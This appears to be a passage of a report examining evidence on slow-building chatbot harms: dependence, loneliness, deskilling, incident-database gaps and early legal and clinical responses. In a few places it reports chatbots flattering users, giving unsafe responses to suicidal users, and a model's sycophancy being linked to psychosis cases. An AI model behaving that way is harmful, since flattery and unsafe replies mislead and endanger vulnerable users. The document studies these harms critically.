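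The conditions the researchers did assign had small and mixed effects. For the same amount of time spent with the chatbot, people who spoke to it were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But those given the more expressive voice talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer conversations do harm, comparing people at equal times leaves out the harm the voice causes by getting people to talk longer. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything.

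The trial had no group without a chatbot. Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both changes. The average participant spent only about two and a half hours with the chatbot in the whole month, little more than Vasiliu's patient spent with his virtual lovers in a day. After the first week, average dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which means few participants can have been seriously dependent. The trial is evidence that how a chatbot talks, and what about, can slightly change how people feel within a month. It does not show whether using a chatbot makes people lonely, or whether any of these changes last.

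Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's behaviour much more precisely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Kirk and colleagues found one for relationship-seeking, which includes joking, claiming to have feelings and showing an interest in the user's life. Adding this "steering vector" to the numbers while the model writes makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder. They set five doses by multiplying the vector by a number, λ, that ranged from −1 (coldest) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (warmest).

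The dose-response curves in this study rose and then fell, unlike with asbestos, where more dust meant more disease. Participants found the moderately warm version, at λ = 0.5, the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.3, not far below the peak at 0.5.

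Over the month, participants' enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions. In the first session they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their sadness when conversations ended grew in every group, slightly faster with the warmer versions. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and wanting it more while liking it less is a possible early sign of dependence. But most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have been the ordinary sadness people feel when something like an evening class ends.

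Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure is less alarming than it sounds. If researchers sort people by whether each of two scores rises or falls, they get four groups, and random ups and downs alone would put roughly a quarter of people in each. The comparison between versions is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected:

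number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with the exposure − share affected without it).

The number needed to harm was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, so the share of people showing the pattern differed by 1 ÷ 23, or about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the paper's odds ratio, this implies that about 25 percent of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern and about 21 percent of people with a cold one, a relative risk of about 1.2. For a warm chatbot combined with emotional topics, the number needed to harm was 11, which implies a relative risk of about 1.5. "Harm" is a strong word here, because the pattern comes from one month of ratings and nobody showed that these people were worse off.

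The trial also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being with standard questionnaires. After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to any of these. People assigned emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. This gap may exist because the political conversations did some good. Compared with people in a separate trial who had only one conversation, the politics group improved and the emotional group stayed the same. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

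The two trials had conflicting results on personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations made people less dependent than conversations on topics they chose freely. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations made people rely on the chatbot more than political ones did, by nearly 9 points out of 100. The trials used different comparison groups and different measures, which may account for some of the conflict. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, and someone debating government policy has little advice to act on.

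Zhao and colleagues used software to block more than thirty AI assistants. People who had given up AI for two weeks were less lonely than people who had given it up for a day, and they reported seeing more people in person. For chatbots, this trial is the closest anyone has come to the experimental evidence on Bradford Hill's list. About 84 percent of participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some of them wrote that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into it. A chatbot may therefore take the place of contact with other people even when its user feels no attachment to it.

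The effect was small, at 0.10 of a standard deviation, enough to move a person of average loneliness past about four people in a hundred. Mood and general well-being did not measurably change. Participants knew they had given up AI, the same weakness as in Meta's Facebook experiment. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 of a standard deviation. But only 76 percent of the two-week group and 66 percent of the one-day group answered that survey, so uneven dropout could have distorted the comparison. The trial supports a short-term effect of everyday AI use on loneliness but did not test whether years of use would do more.

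People who had had ChatGPT accounts longer benefited more from giving it up, but their daily minutes of use made no difference to how much they benefited. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, found worse outcomes among people with more daily minutes of use, and Milton and colleagues found that frequency of use mattered but session length did not. Researchers do not yet know which measure of exposure to use, and the Australian dispute over keystrokes showed that this choice can matter a great deal.

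### Confiding in a companion

AI companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) found in experiments that talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person.

The relief may not last. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, some texted with a student they did not know, some chatted daily with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the AI companion did no better than the journal. This result and the finding of relief may both be right, because a conversation can cheer someone up every evening and still leave them just as lonely the next day.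 Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that their warm chatbots improved people's mood after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month.

The best-known study of confiding in AI companions, first titled *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. People who used the service mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was widest among those who confided most. But more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being.

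The result on confiding depends on who counts as a companionship user. It holds for the 12 percent who chose companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers instead counted the 51 percent who described a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner", the gap was no longer clearly wider among people who confided more.

Accounts of the study often went further than its data. Stanford University (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, whose laboratory did the research, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". *Social Junk Food* (SmarterArticles, 2026) claimed that confiding in someone usually brings people closer, but that this rule "inverts" with a chatbot. But Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, and they acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to confide in it. About 18 percent of the most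 confiding conversations involved suicidal thoughts, and many of those users were presumably already in distress. The study supports a link between a kind of exposure and low well-being but cannot show which came first.

A second study by the same laboratory, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lasted long enough to address that question. It surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The only links were small and indirect. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were heavy users at the end saw less of other people and felt worse. The second survey measured use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Someone whose year had gone badly might then have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot.

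Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants took part again. Most of the rest had left the survey platform, but those who had used chatbots most intensively were also less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but they could not know how the missing participants had fared. Merewether's survey of asbestos workers had a similar gap.

*do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app company's website, describes another 12-month study, of more than 2,000 adults. Those who used chatbots more for company later became lonelier, and lonelier people later used chatbots more. If that is right, each makes the other worse, which would also explain why short trials find so little, since the effect could take months to build up. No one has yet randomly assigned people to use or avoid a companion for a year. A trial that gave vulnerable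 people a product suspected of harming them would be hard to justify, though one that limited existing use for a year would be easier to defend.

### Losing a skill while the results stay good

People who depend on AI for practical tasks may get good results for years while losing the ability to do them without it. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, call such a harm "asymptomatic", like a disease that does damage before the patient feels ill. They spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The AI drafts a plan for delivering enough radiation to the tumour while sparing healthy organs, and the staff review and adjust it.

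The system was a success by the hospital's own measures. Planning was 15 percent faster and the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist, a specialist who draws up the plans, used to draft three or four by hand and now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's suggestion. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." No errors resulted, so the change did not show up in the hospital's figures. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand. Ehsan and colleagues call this later stage, when people notice the decline, a chronic harm.

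The evidence is almost entirely what staff said about themselves. In one informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without the AI and took longer than they used to, but the paper reports no timings from before the AI arrived. People can also badly misjudge how AI affects their work. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI while believing it made them at least 20 percent faster. The study of cancer staff gives good evidence that AI changed how they worked within months. It makes a lasting loss of skill plausible but does not measure one.

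Measuring the loss means testing people without the AI. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They still did some examinations without it, so Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

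The finding, published in 2025, is the most discussed evidence of deskilling by AI, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to it:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find.
- The researchers did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths.
- Only nineteen doctors took part.
- Doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per examination or fewer advanced growths.
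- An earlier randomized trial had found that this kind of AI did not help doctors detect more in the first place.

The difference between the patients is the most serious of these problems, because it could explain the whole fall even if no doctor got worse. The result on advanced growths matters less, since these growths are rarer, so a real decline would be harder to detect. The earlier trial also matters little, because people can come to rely on a tool that does not help them.

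Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. If their performance did fall, they may have become less attentive rather than less able, which might be easier to reverse. The study supports a short-term change in performance after exposure to AI, but nobody has shown whether the change would persist if the doctors worked without AI for a few months.

Beginners who use AI may never acquire the skill. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those allowed to use AI scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, while the others scored 67 percent. *Healthy skepticism in AI* summarizes this as faster work but less skill, though the difference in speed was small enough to be due to chance. Because the researchers chose at random who could use AI, the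 AI very probably caused the lower scores. But they gave the quiz right after a short task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up with practice.

Ehsan and colleagues also worried about beginners. Experienced staff tended to know when to distrust the AI, while less experienced colleagues sometimes trusted it even in complex cases. A veteran whose skill has faded can notice that she is slower than she used to be, but a trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier period without it that he or anyone else could use for comparison.

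Losing a skill is a harm only if someone still needs it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that a person and an AI together are often more capable than the person alone, and that the record of earlier technologies gives little reason to expect widespread deskilling. The hospital would need the old skill if the system went down for a week. It also needs the skill every day, because staff approve each plan so that someone will catch the AI's mistakes, and they are less likely to catch them if their judgment has weakened.

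A few staff members had already found ways to keep in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly bet in which the team predicted the AI's output before seeing it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. If the hospital timed and scored the plans people made by hand, it would also have the measurements the study lacked.

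## Would a slow-building harm from AI show up in the records now kept?

Staff at the cancer hospital slowly lost their feel for planning radiation treatment, but no errors resulted, so there was no event a journalist could easily have reported. This matters because the main incident databases, which are public collections of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, draw mostly on the news.

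### How a case gets into a database

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom send in articles they happen to have read. Human editors then decide whether an article describes a new incident, belongs to one already on file or falls outside the database's scope. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database. 
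A group of 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated collection, with 9,218 incidents by the same count. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that concern AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days and is likely to treat later articles, such as one about a lawsuit, as a separate event.

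Definitions also limit which harms are recorded. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a "specific event or traceable episode". Editors must be able to say what happened, to whom, in what setting and when. They file a recurring concern with no such event as an "issue", however important the topic. A year of conversations with an AI that ends in a hospital admission could count as an episode, but a year that only leaves someone with fewer friends probably could not.

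The OECD's definition is wider, covering any "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm, including harm to health, so in principle it could include emotional dependence. In practice this makes little difference, because the monitor includes only cases that a news outlet has reported.

### What the counts leave out

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, whose definition of an incident requires a "sudden" event. They warn that neither collection is likely to capture harms that have no single triggering event, such as addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking. Their main finding was that most reported incidents harmed people other than the user. Addiction and isolation mainly harm users, so a record that included them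 might show a different balance between users and others.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in incidents involving children. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, they coded 1,331 incidents, most of them from the OECD monitor. The main harm to the child was sexualization, often through faked nude images, in 316 incidents, and addiction or compulsive use in 79. Slow-building harms therefore do sometimes make the news, though some of the 79 incidents may concern recommendation systems rather than chatbots. The researchers caution that the ranking reflects what people report, and that dependence is "structurally underreported" because it builds up in private and seldom produces an event to report.

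Their coding can also hide a slow-building harm inside a sudden one. Each incident gets a single code for the harm to the individual, so a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024, after months of attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, counts under loss of life. The attachment appears only in a separate code for what went wrong with the product, and a count of dependence cases would leave him out.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI played a part, and record it. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the definition. If half of all cases dropped out at each step, only 1 in 64 would get through. A slow-building harm often drops out at the first or second step. A man who has grown lonelier over a year may not have noticed, or may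 blame his new job.

Even harms that make the news are covered unevenly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A small companion app used mainly in Indonesia could harm many people before any entry appeared in them.

### Reports without a denominator

A rise in reports does not show that a product is becoming more dangerous, because more people may be using it. Suppose reports about a chatbot double while its use triples:

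| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 3 million |
| Reports of harm | 100 | 200 |
| Reports per million users | 100 | 67 |

Suppose a database receives twice as many reports of harm in its second year, while the number of users triples. Reports per user have fallen by a third, but the database shows only that reports doubled. People's willingness to report can also change. If publicity made harmed users twice as likely to report in the second year, the true number of harms stayed the same and harms per user fell by two thirds.

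Researchers at the OECD have found that the number of incidents in their monitor is rising, but that incidents remain a stable share of all AI-related news events. Measuring incidents as a share adjusts for growth in news about AI, but not for growth in the use of AI.

Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support about it. They estimated that chatbots gave unsafe responses in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of unsafe responses rose by about two thirds, but their share of the conversations fell from 60 to 33 percent. When the researchers searched the OECD monitor for the same harm and removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of these cases had ended in physical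 harm, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests how little of this harm reaches the news.

The improvement is less certain than it looks, because the researchers applied OpenAI's ratings of its own models to every company's chatbots. They also assumed that the same share of users had these conversations throughout, so the tripling reflects only growth in the number of users. They calculated a 59 percent probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

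When a harm builds slowly, dividing cases by even an accurate count of users can make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and one in 1,000 of them becomes dependent after two years. By then the company has three million users, most of them new. The 1,000 cases amount to one in 3,000 users, although the risk for anyone who stays two years is still one in 1,000. A useful denominator has to reflect how long each person has been exposed, which Merewether took into account when he sorted asbestos workers by years of service.

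### Methods from disease surveillance

Public-health agencies have long worked with late and incomplete reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the agencies' methods to AI. It corrects incident counts for reporting delay, divides them by a measure of use and adjusts them for media attention. If past records show that only half of a month's incidents reach the database within three months, for example, an analyst can double the count at that point. The correction for delay estimates harms that have happened but haven't yet been reported. It can't allow for latency, because people can't report a harm until it appears.

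Abraham and colleagues then want experts to declare which of six phases a type of harm has reached, much as governments declared phases of the COVID-19 pandemic:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, which does not show that none exists |
| Rare occurrence | Cases appear now and then |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use |
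| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severity |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls work and cases are few |

They tested the approach on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles driven each year. Monthly counts in the AI Incident Database matched this official record only very weakly, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they used a fixed set of rules to assign phases to each series, the two agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

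The researchers concluded that people who know the industry have to interpret the counts. They read the news reports themselves and picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They acknowledged that these events changed how many cars were on the road rather than how dangerous each car was. They had also analysed the official figures for the same paper, so their reading was not a blind test of expert judgment.

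Crashes should be among the easiest harms for a news-based database to track, because they are sudden and visible and the police may attend. If the database tracked them this badly, its counts are very unlikely to be a reliable guide to dependence. The phases may still help officials state what they don't know. An official who has to declare "no evidenced occurrence", with its warning attached, is less likely to treat a lack of reports as proof of safety.

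### Asking people to report harm

Another approach is to collect reports from the people affected and look for patterns among them. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) compare each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. If teenagers are 10 percent of a chatbot's users but send 17.5 percent of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor (β) of 1.75.

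Teenagers might simply complain more readily, so the method allows for that. Let *b* be the most by which a group's number of reports per actual harm could exceed the average. Then

relative risk of the group ≥ β ÷ *b*.

If teenagers over-report by no more than 25 percent, *b* is 1.25 and their relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4. The test can be repeated after each new report while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a set limit. On records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the test found groups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the data first used to identify them.

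The groups could also be levels of use, such as people who talk to a companion for more than two hours a day. Reports could then give early evidence of an exposure–response relationship, if the company disclosed what share of its users were in each group. But this relative risk compares a group with the average user, not with people who don't use the system, so a chatbot that harmed all its users equally would produce no over-represented group. The result also depends on *b*, which nobody knows. After a widely reported lawsuit about a teenager, parents might report twice as readily as other people, and a β of 1.75 would then not show that teenagers were at higher risk.

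Governments could run such a system themselves. In 2025 an expert group in California proposed requiring AI developers to report adverse events and letting users report them voluntarily. The group wanted the state to begin with a narrow set of harms, because broad criteria in earlier systems had made the useful reports hard to find among the rest. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting as unsettled, and warns that collecting reports does not in itself reduce risk.

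This proposal is based partly on the systems that collect reports of side effects from drugs and vaccines, which have well-known weaknesses. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug reactions and found that typically about 94 percent went unreported. Publicity can cause a sudden rise in reports, and a report shows only that an illness followed a treatment, not that the treatment caused it.

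These reporting systems work best for unusual reactions that follow quickly. In 1999 American officials suspended a new rotavirus vaccine after only 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants, most of whom had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The painkiller Vioxx was a harder case because the heart attacks and strokes it caused are common anyway. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a randomized trial in which the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of use. Dependence and loneliness are more like the Vioxx cases, since both are common without AI and a doctor would have no particular reason to report them.

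### Studying AI as an exposure

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, want researchers to study AI as they study diet or air pollution, instead of waiting for reports of harm. They compare most existing experiments to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. They also object to relying on companies' usage data, which leave out everyone who does not use the product.

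Parikh and colleagues describe several roles AI could play in a chain of causes. It is the exposure when a teenager's use of a companion chatbot affects her mood. It is a mediator when it passes on the effect of something else, as when loneliness leads her to a chatbot that takes up time she would have spent with friends. It is an effect modifier when it makes another cause stronger or weaker, as a good diagnostic system might do by making a doctor's inexperience matter less. AI can also be a confounder, distorting a comparison because it influences both things under study. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the mediator and modifier roles still lack direct evidence.

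The role a researcher assigns to chatbot use changes the analysis. If loneliness leads to depression partly through chatbot use, a researcher who adjusts for chatbot use will underestimate how harmful loneliness is.

Their worked example is a design for a study of chatbots and depression, and it has no results yet. It would follow teenagers aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression. Researchers would measure their chatbot use for 12 months by asking them about it and by recording app use on their phones. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, identified by a doctor or by a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The researchers would allow for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

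Starting with teenagers who have no diagnosis of depression would help to establish whether the chatbot use or the depression came first, but it would not settle the question, because a teenager may have been low for months without seeing a doctor. It would also exclude those with a history of depression, who may be the most vulnerable. The chatbots themselves would change during the year, as exposures can over the longer delay before a slow-building harm appears.

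Parikh and colleagues also point out that AI breaks an assumption behind most such studies, which is that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome and that the exposure is the same for everyone who receives it. Suppose Anna spends her evenings with a chatbot and stops calling Beth, who has never used one. If Anna's loneliness rises by two points and Beth's by one, comparing them shows a difference of only one point, which understates the harm to Anna by half and misses the harm to Beth. Asbestos raised a similar difficulty because workers carried dust home, so a study that used their wives as the unexposed group would have underestimated the danger.

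A chatbot adapts to each user, so one person may spend an hour a day being flattered by it while another spends the hour learning algebra. Recording only the hours would treat these as the same exposure.

### Who holds the records

Outside researchers have to find substitutes for the companies' own records of exposure. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Character.AI offers them no interface for collecting data. The researchers in that study could not see conversations, so they studied the descriptions people had written for their chatbots. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 transcripts donated by users. After screening, 98 dialogues from Character.AI remained, from 47 people who had chosen what to share. *Cloze* (Flathers, Cipriani and Torous, 2026) describes a platform on which researchers can run their own monitored conversations, because consumer chatbots give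 them little control and export data inconsistently. The platform records every message and the version of the model that wrote it, but participants know they are in a study, so it cannot show how people use chatbots at home.

New laws do little to open the companies' logs. Mengesha and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell authorities about serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The authorities do not have to publish these reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the accompanying code of practice, which asks companies to reconstruct "the chain of events" that led to the incident. A company could do this for a death but would have trouble doing it for a person's gradual loss of friends.

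The Act also requires companies to monitor their products after release. That duty is better suited to slow-building harms, but the Act does not specify how to analyse the data. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Neither requires companies to make the incident reports public. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI.

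Researchers who studied asbestos could combine records from several sources:

| What the study needs | Asbestos | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A list of exposed people | Company or union records | Company accounts |
| The amount of exposure | Job and years of service | Company logs of each conversation |
| Who came to harm | Medical examinations and death certificates | Surveys, and some medical records |
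| The usual rate of harm | National death rates | Surveys |
| A right to enter and look | Factory inspectors | No close equivalent |

Parikh and colleagues contrast AI with environmental and drug research, where governments require reporting that gives researchers independent access to data. Occupational researchers had less independent access, as Doll's reliance on Turner & Newall showed. But employers did not control the factory inspectors, union lists or death registers.

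A chatbot company's logs are far more precise than anything Merewether had, since they can show the minute each conversation began. They contain little about what happens to users afterwards, and nothing once a user leaves. In the second survey by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 respondents had stopped using chatbots. They could still report how they were, but a study based only on Character.AI's logs would have lost track of them. Researchers would have to link the logs to surveys or health records, with users' consent. They would also have to find out who was behind each account, since a teenager may give a false age and use three companies' chatbots in one evening.

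## Who has recognized these AI harms so far, and in what sense?

Several health bodies, lawmakers and courts have already acted on at least one of the three suspected harms, even though researchers have not yet linked chatbot logs with health records. Emotional dependence has the strongest recognition, because a few laws now name it. Sycophancy is the subject of a warning letter from 42 attorneys general. Deskilling has received little recognition beyond some pages in an expert report.

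### Health and expert bodies

In March 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a call to recognize generative AI use as "a public mental health concern". Participants in a workshop wrote the recommendation. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), a news item from one of its departments, describes the workshop as an online meeting of more than 30 specialists on 29 January. The Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a Dutch university centre that WHO has chosen as a partner, organized it with WHO's support. HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026) is typical of the coverage. Its headline credits the call to WHO, though the article mentions the workshop.

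The organizers' account, TU Delft's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026), uses "risk" where WHO's account uses "concern". It adds that the discussions will feed into a roadmap for "key actors such as the WHO", so the organizers saw WHO as a recipient of the advice rather than its source. Neither account mentions a review of the evidence on harm, and one participant called for independent funding to test the effects. The group named emotional dependence as a long-term outcome to monitor. Nobody is required to act on the group's advice, whereas gaming disorder became a diagnosis when WHO's member states adopted ICD-11.

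The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is probably the most authoritative document so far to treat something like deskilling as a risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, some 30 countries backed it, and more than 100 experts contributed. It discusses weaker critical thinking and too much trust in automated advice as risks that everyday use poses to human autonomy. Its evidence on lost skills includes the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. It also finds that a small share of companion app users show signs of growing loneliness and withdrawal. However, the report summarizes research for governments and recommends no policy.

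In July 2026, *The Lancet Psychiatry* published a position paper by Jake Linardon of Deakin University and 19 co-authors. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), they found that research was fragmented and safeguards were "largely absent", and they called for comparative trials and standard safety tests. But their subject was AI in mental health care, which mostly excludes uses such as talking to a companion app every night out of boredom.

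The AI Psychological Research Coalition is concerned with people like him. Zak Stein, a psychologist, founded it with support from a University of North Carolina research centre and several campaigning groups. When the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) announced in February that it was joining, the coalition was still called the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition. It held its first conference on 19 and 20 October, by invitation only, and expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. It announced the outcome in the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), a press release. The participants had agreed on seven areas that urgently need research:

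- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- cognitive functioning, including learning
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships
- processes within the person, such as identity and the regulation of emotion
- overreliance and dependency, including "addictive-like" use
- epistemology and information
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

The list includes dependence by name. Deskilling would fit under cognitive functioning. Sycophancy has no entry of its own, but it could play a part in several areas.

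One speaker, Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event, declared a "public health emergency". A list of questions that researchers have yet to answer does not support so strong a term, and neither do the new figures from the meeting. Mitch Prinstein, one of the organizers, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state. Two to four in each classroom (8 to 16 percent of a class of 25) said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. That preference is striking, but the survey did not show that these children were worse off for it, or whether they had friends.

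The coalition's literature review calls itself "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Campaigners can be right before researchers, as Nancy Tait was about plumbers and joiners. But the coalition also collects anonymous stories from adults who have noticed changes after long use of AI, and these will have the same weakness as the 185 reports to the Human Line Project.

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) gives more attention to why people turn to chatbots for support, citing loneliness, a shortage of therapists and the low cost of the technology. People who cannot see a therapist may get no help at all without a chatbot.

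### Proposals for a diagnosis

Neither the ICD nor the DSM contains a disorder of chatbot use, but researchers have proposed several. Garcia (2024), in *Addressing the Mental Health Implications of ChatGPT Dependency*, discussed a "ChatGPT-Dependency Disorder" but called the concept speculative. The American Psychiatric Association's podcast *Psych News Special Report AI Induced Psychosis* presents a preliminary proposal for a syndrome called AI-induced psychosis. The association also publishes the DSM, but it has only discussed the proposal, not adopted it.

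A committee writing criteria for dependence would struggle to find an agreed starting point. Vasiliu arranges the terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, then dependence, then addiction at the top. He defines problematic use by impairment or distress, yet dependence, the more severe level, need not involve any well-defined impairment. Published rates also vary widely. He cites a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe that found addictive patterns in 32.7 percent, and criteria that a third of students meet are unlikely to identify a disorder.

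Allen Frances, who led the work on the DSM's fourth edition, thinks it is "far too early" for new diagnoses. In *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), he explains that chatbots had been widely available for only three years and few systematic studies existed. He is right, but he also calls chatbot dependence "probably lifelong and difficult to cure", which nobody could know after three years. His practical advice is better: clinicians should ask about chatbots whenever a patient has new or worsening symptoms. Asking takes almost no effort, and it would put exposure into medical records before anyone has agreed on a diagnosis, giving researchers something like the full work histories Merewether took, which made his study possible.

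Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports a search of the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Zachary Bergson and colleagues classified 28 of them, about 1 in 7,700, as having AI psychosis, which they defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use. In 18 of these people (64 percent), the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. In another six (21 percent), the delusions were about the chatbot. That leaves at most four people in whom the chatbot might have triggered new symptoms.

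The researchers also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but had apparently not used it. A diagnosis based on the content of delusions would confuse the two groups, so criteria would have to include evidence of exposure. Even with that evidence, a psychiatrist could seldom say that the exposure was the cause. Twenty-four of the 28 cases of AI psychosis came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this timing with that model's sycophancy. But more than half of the study period came after the release, and chatbot use was growing throughout. The team also used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

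Sears (2026), in *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?*, reports that the American Psychiatric Association is now planning the next DSM. An AI-related condition would most likely enter it through the section for conditions that need further study, where an entry can stay for a long time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that internet gaming disorder, which the association listed in that section in 2013, is still there.

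### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have responded to dependence on AI faster than psychiatrists have. A law can forbid a company to encourage dependence without settling whether it is an illness.

| Law | In force | Closest it comes to a slow-building harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Bans manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Makes chatbots remind minors to take breaks |
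| China, rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Make providers watch for dependence and step in |
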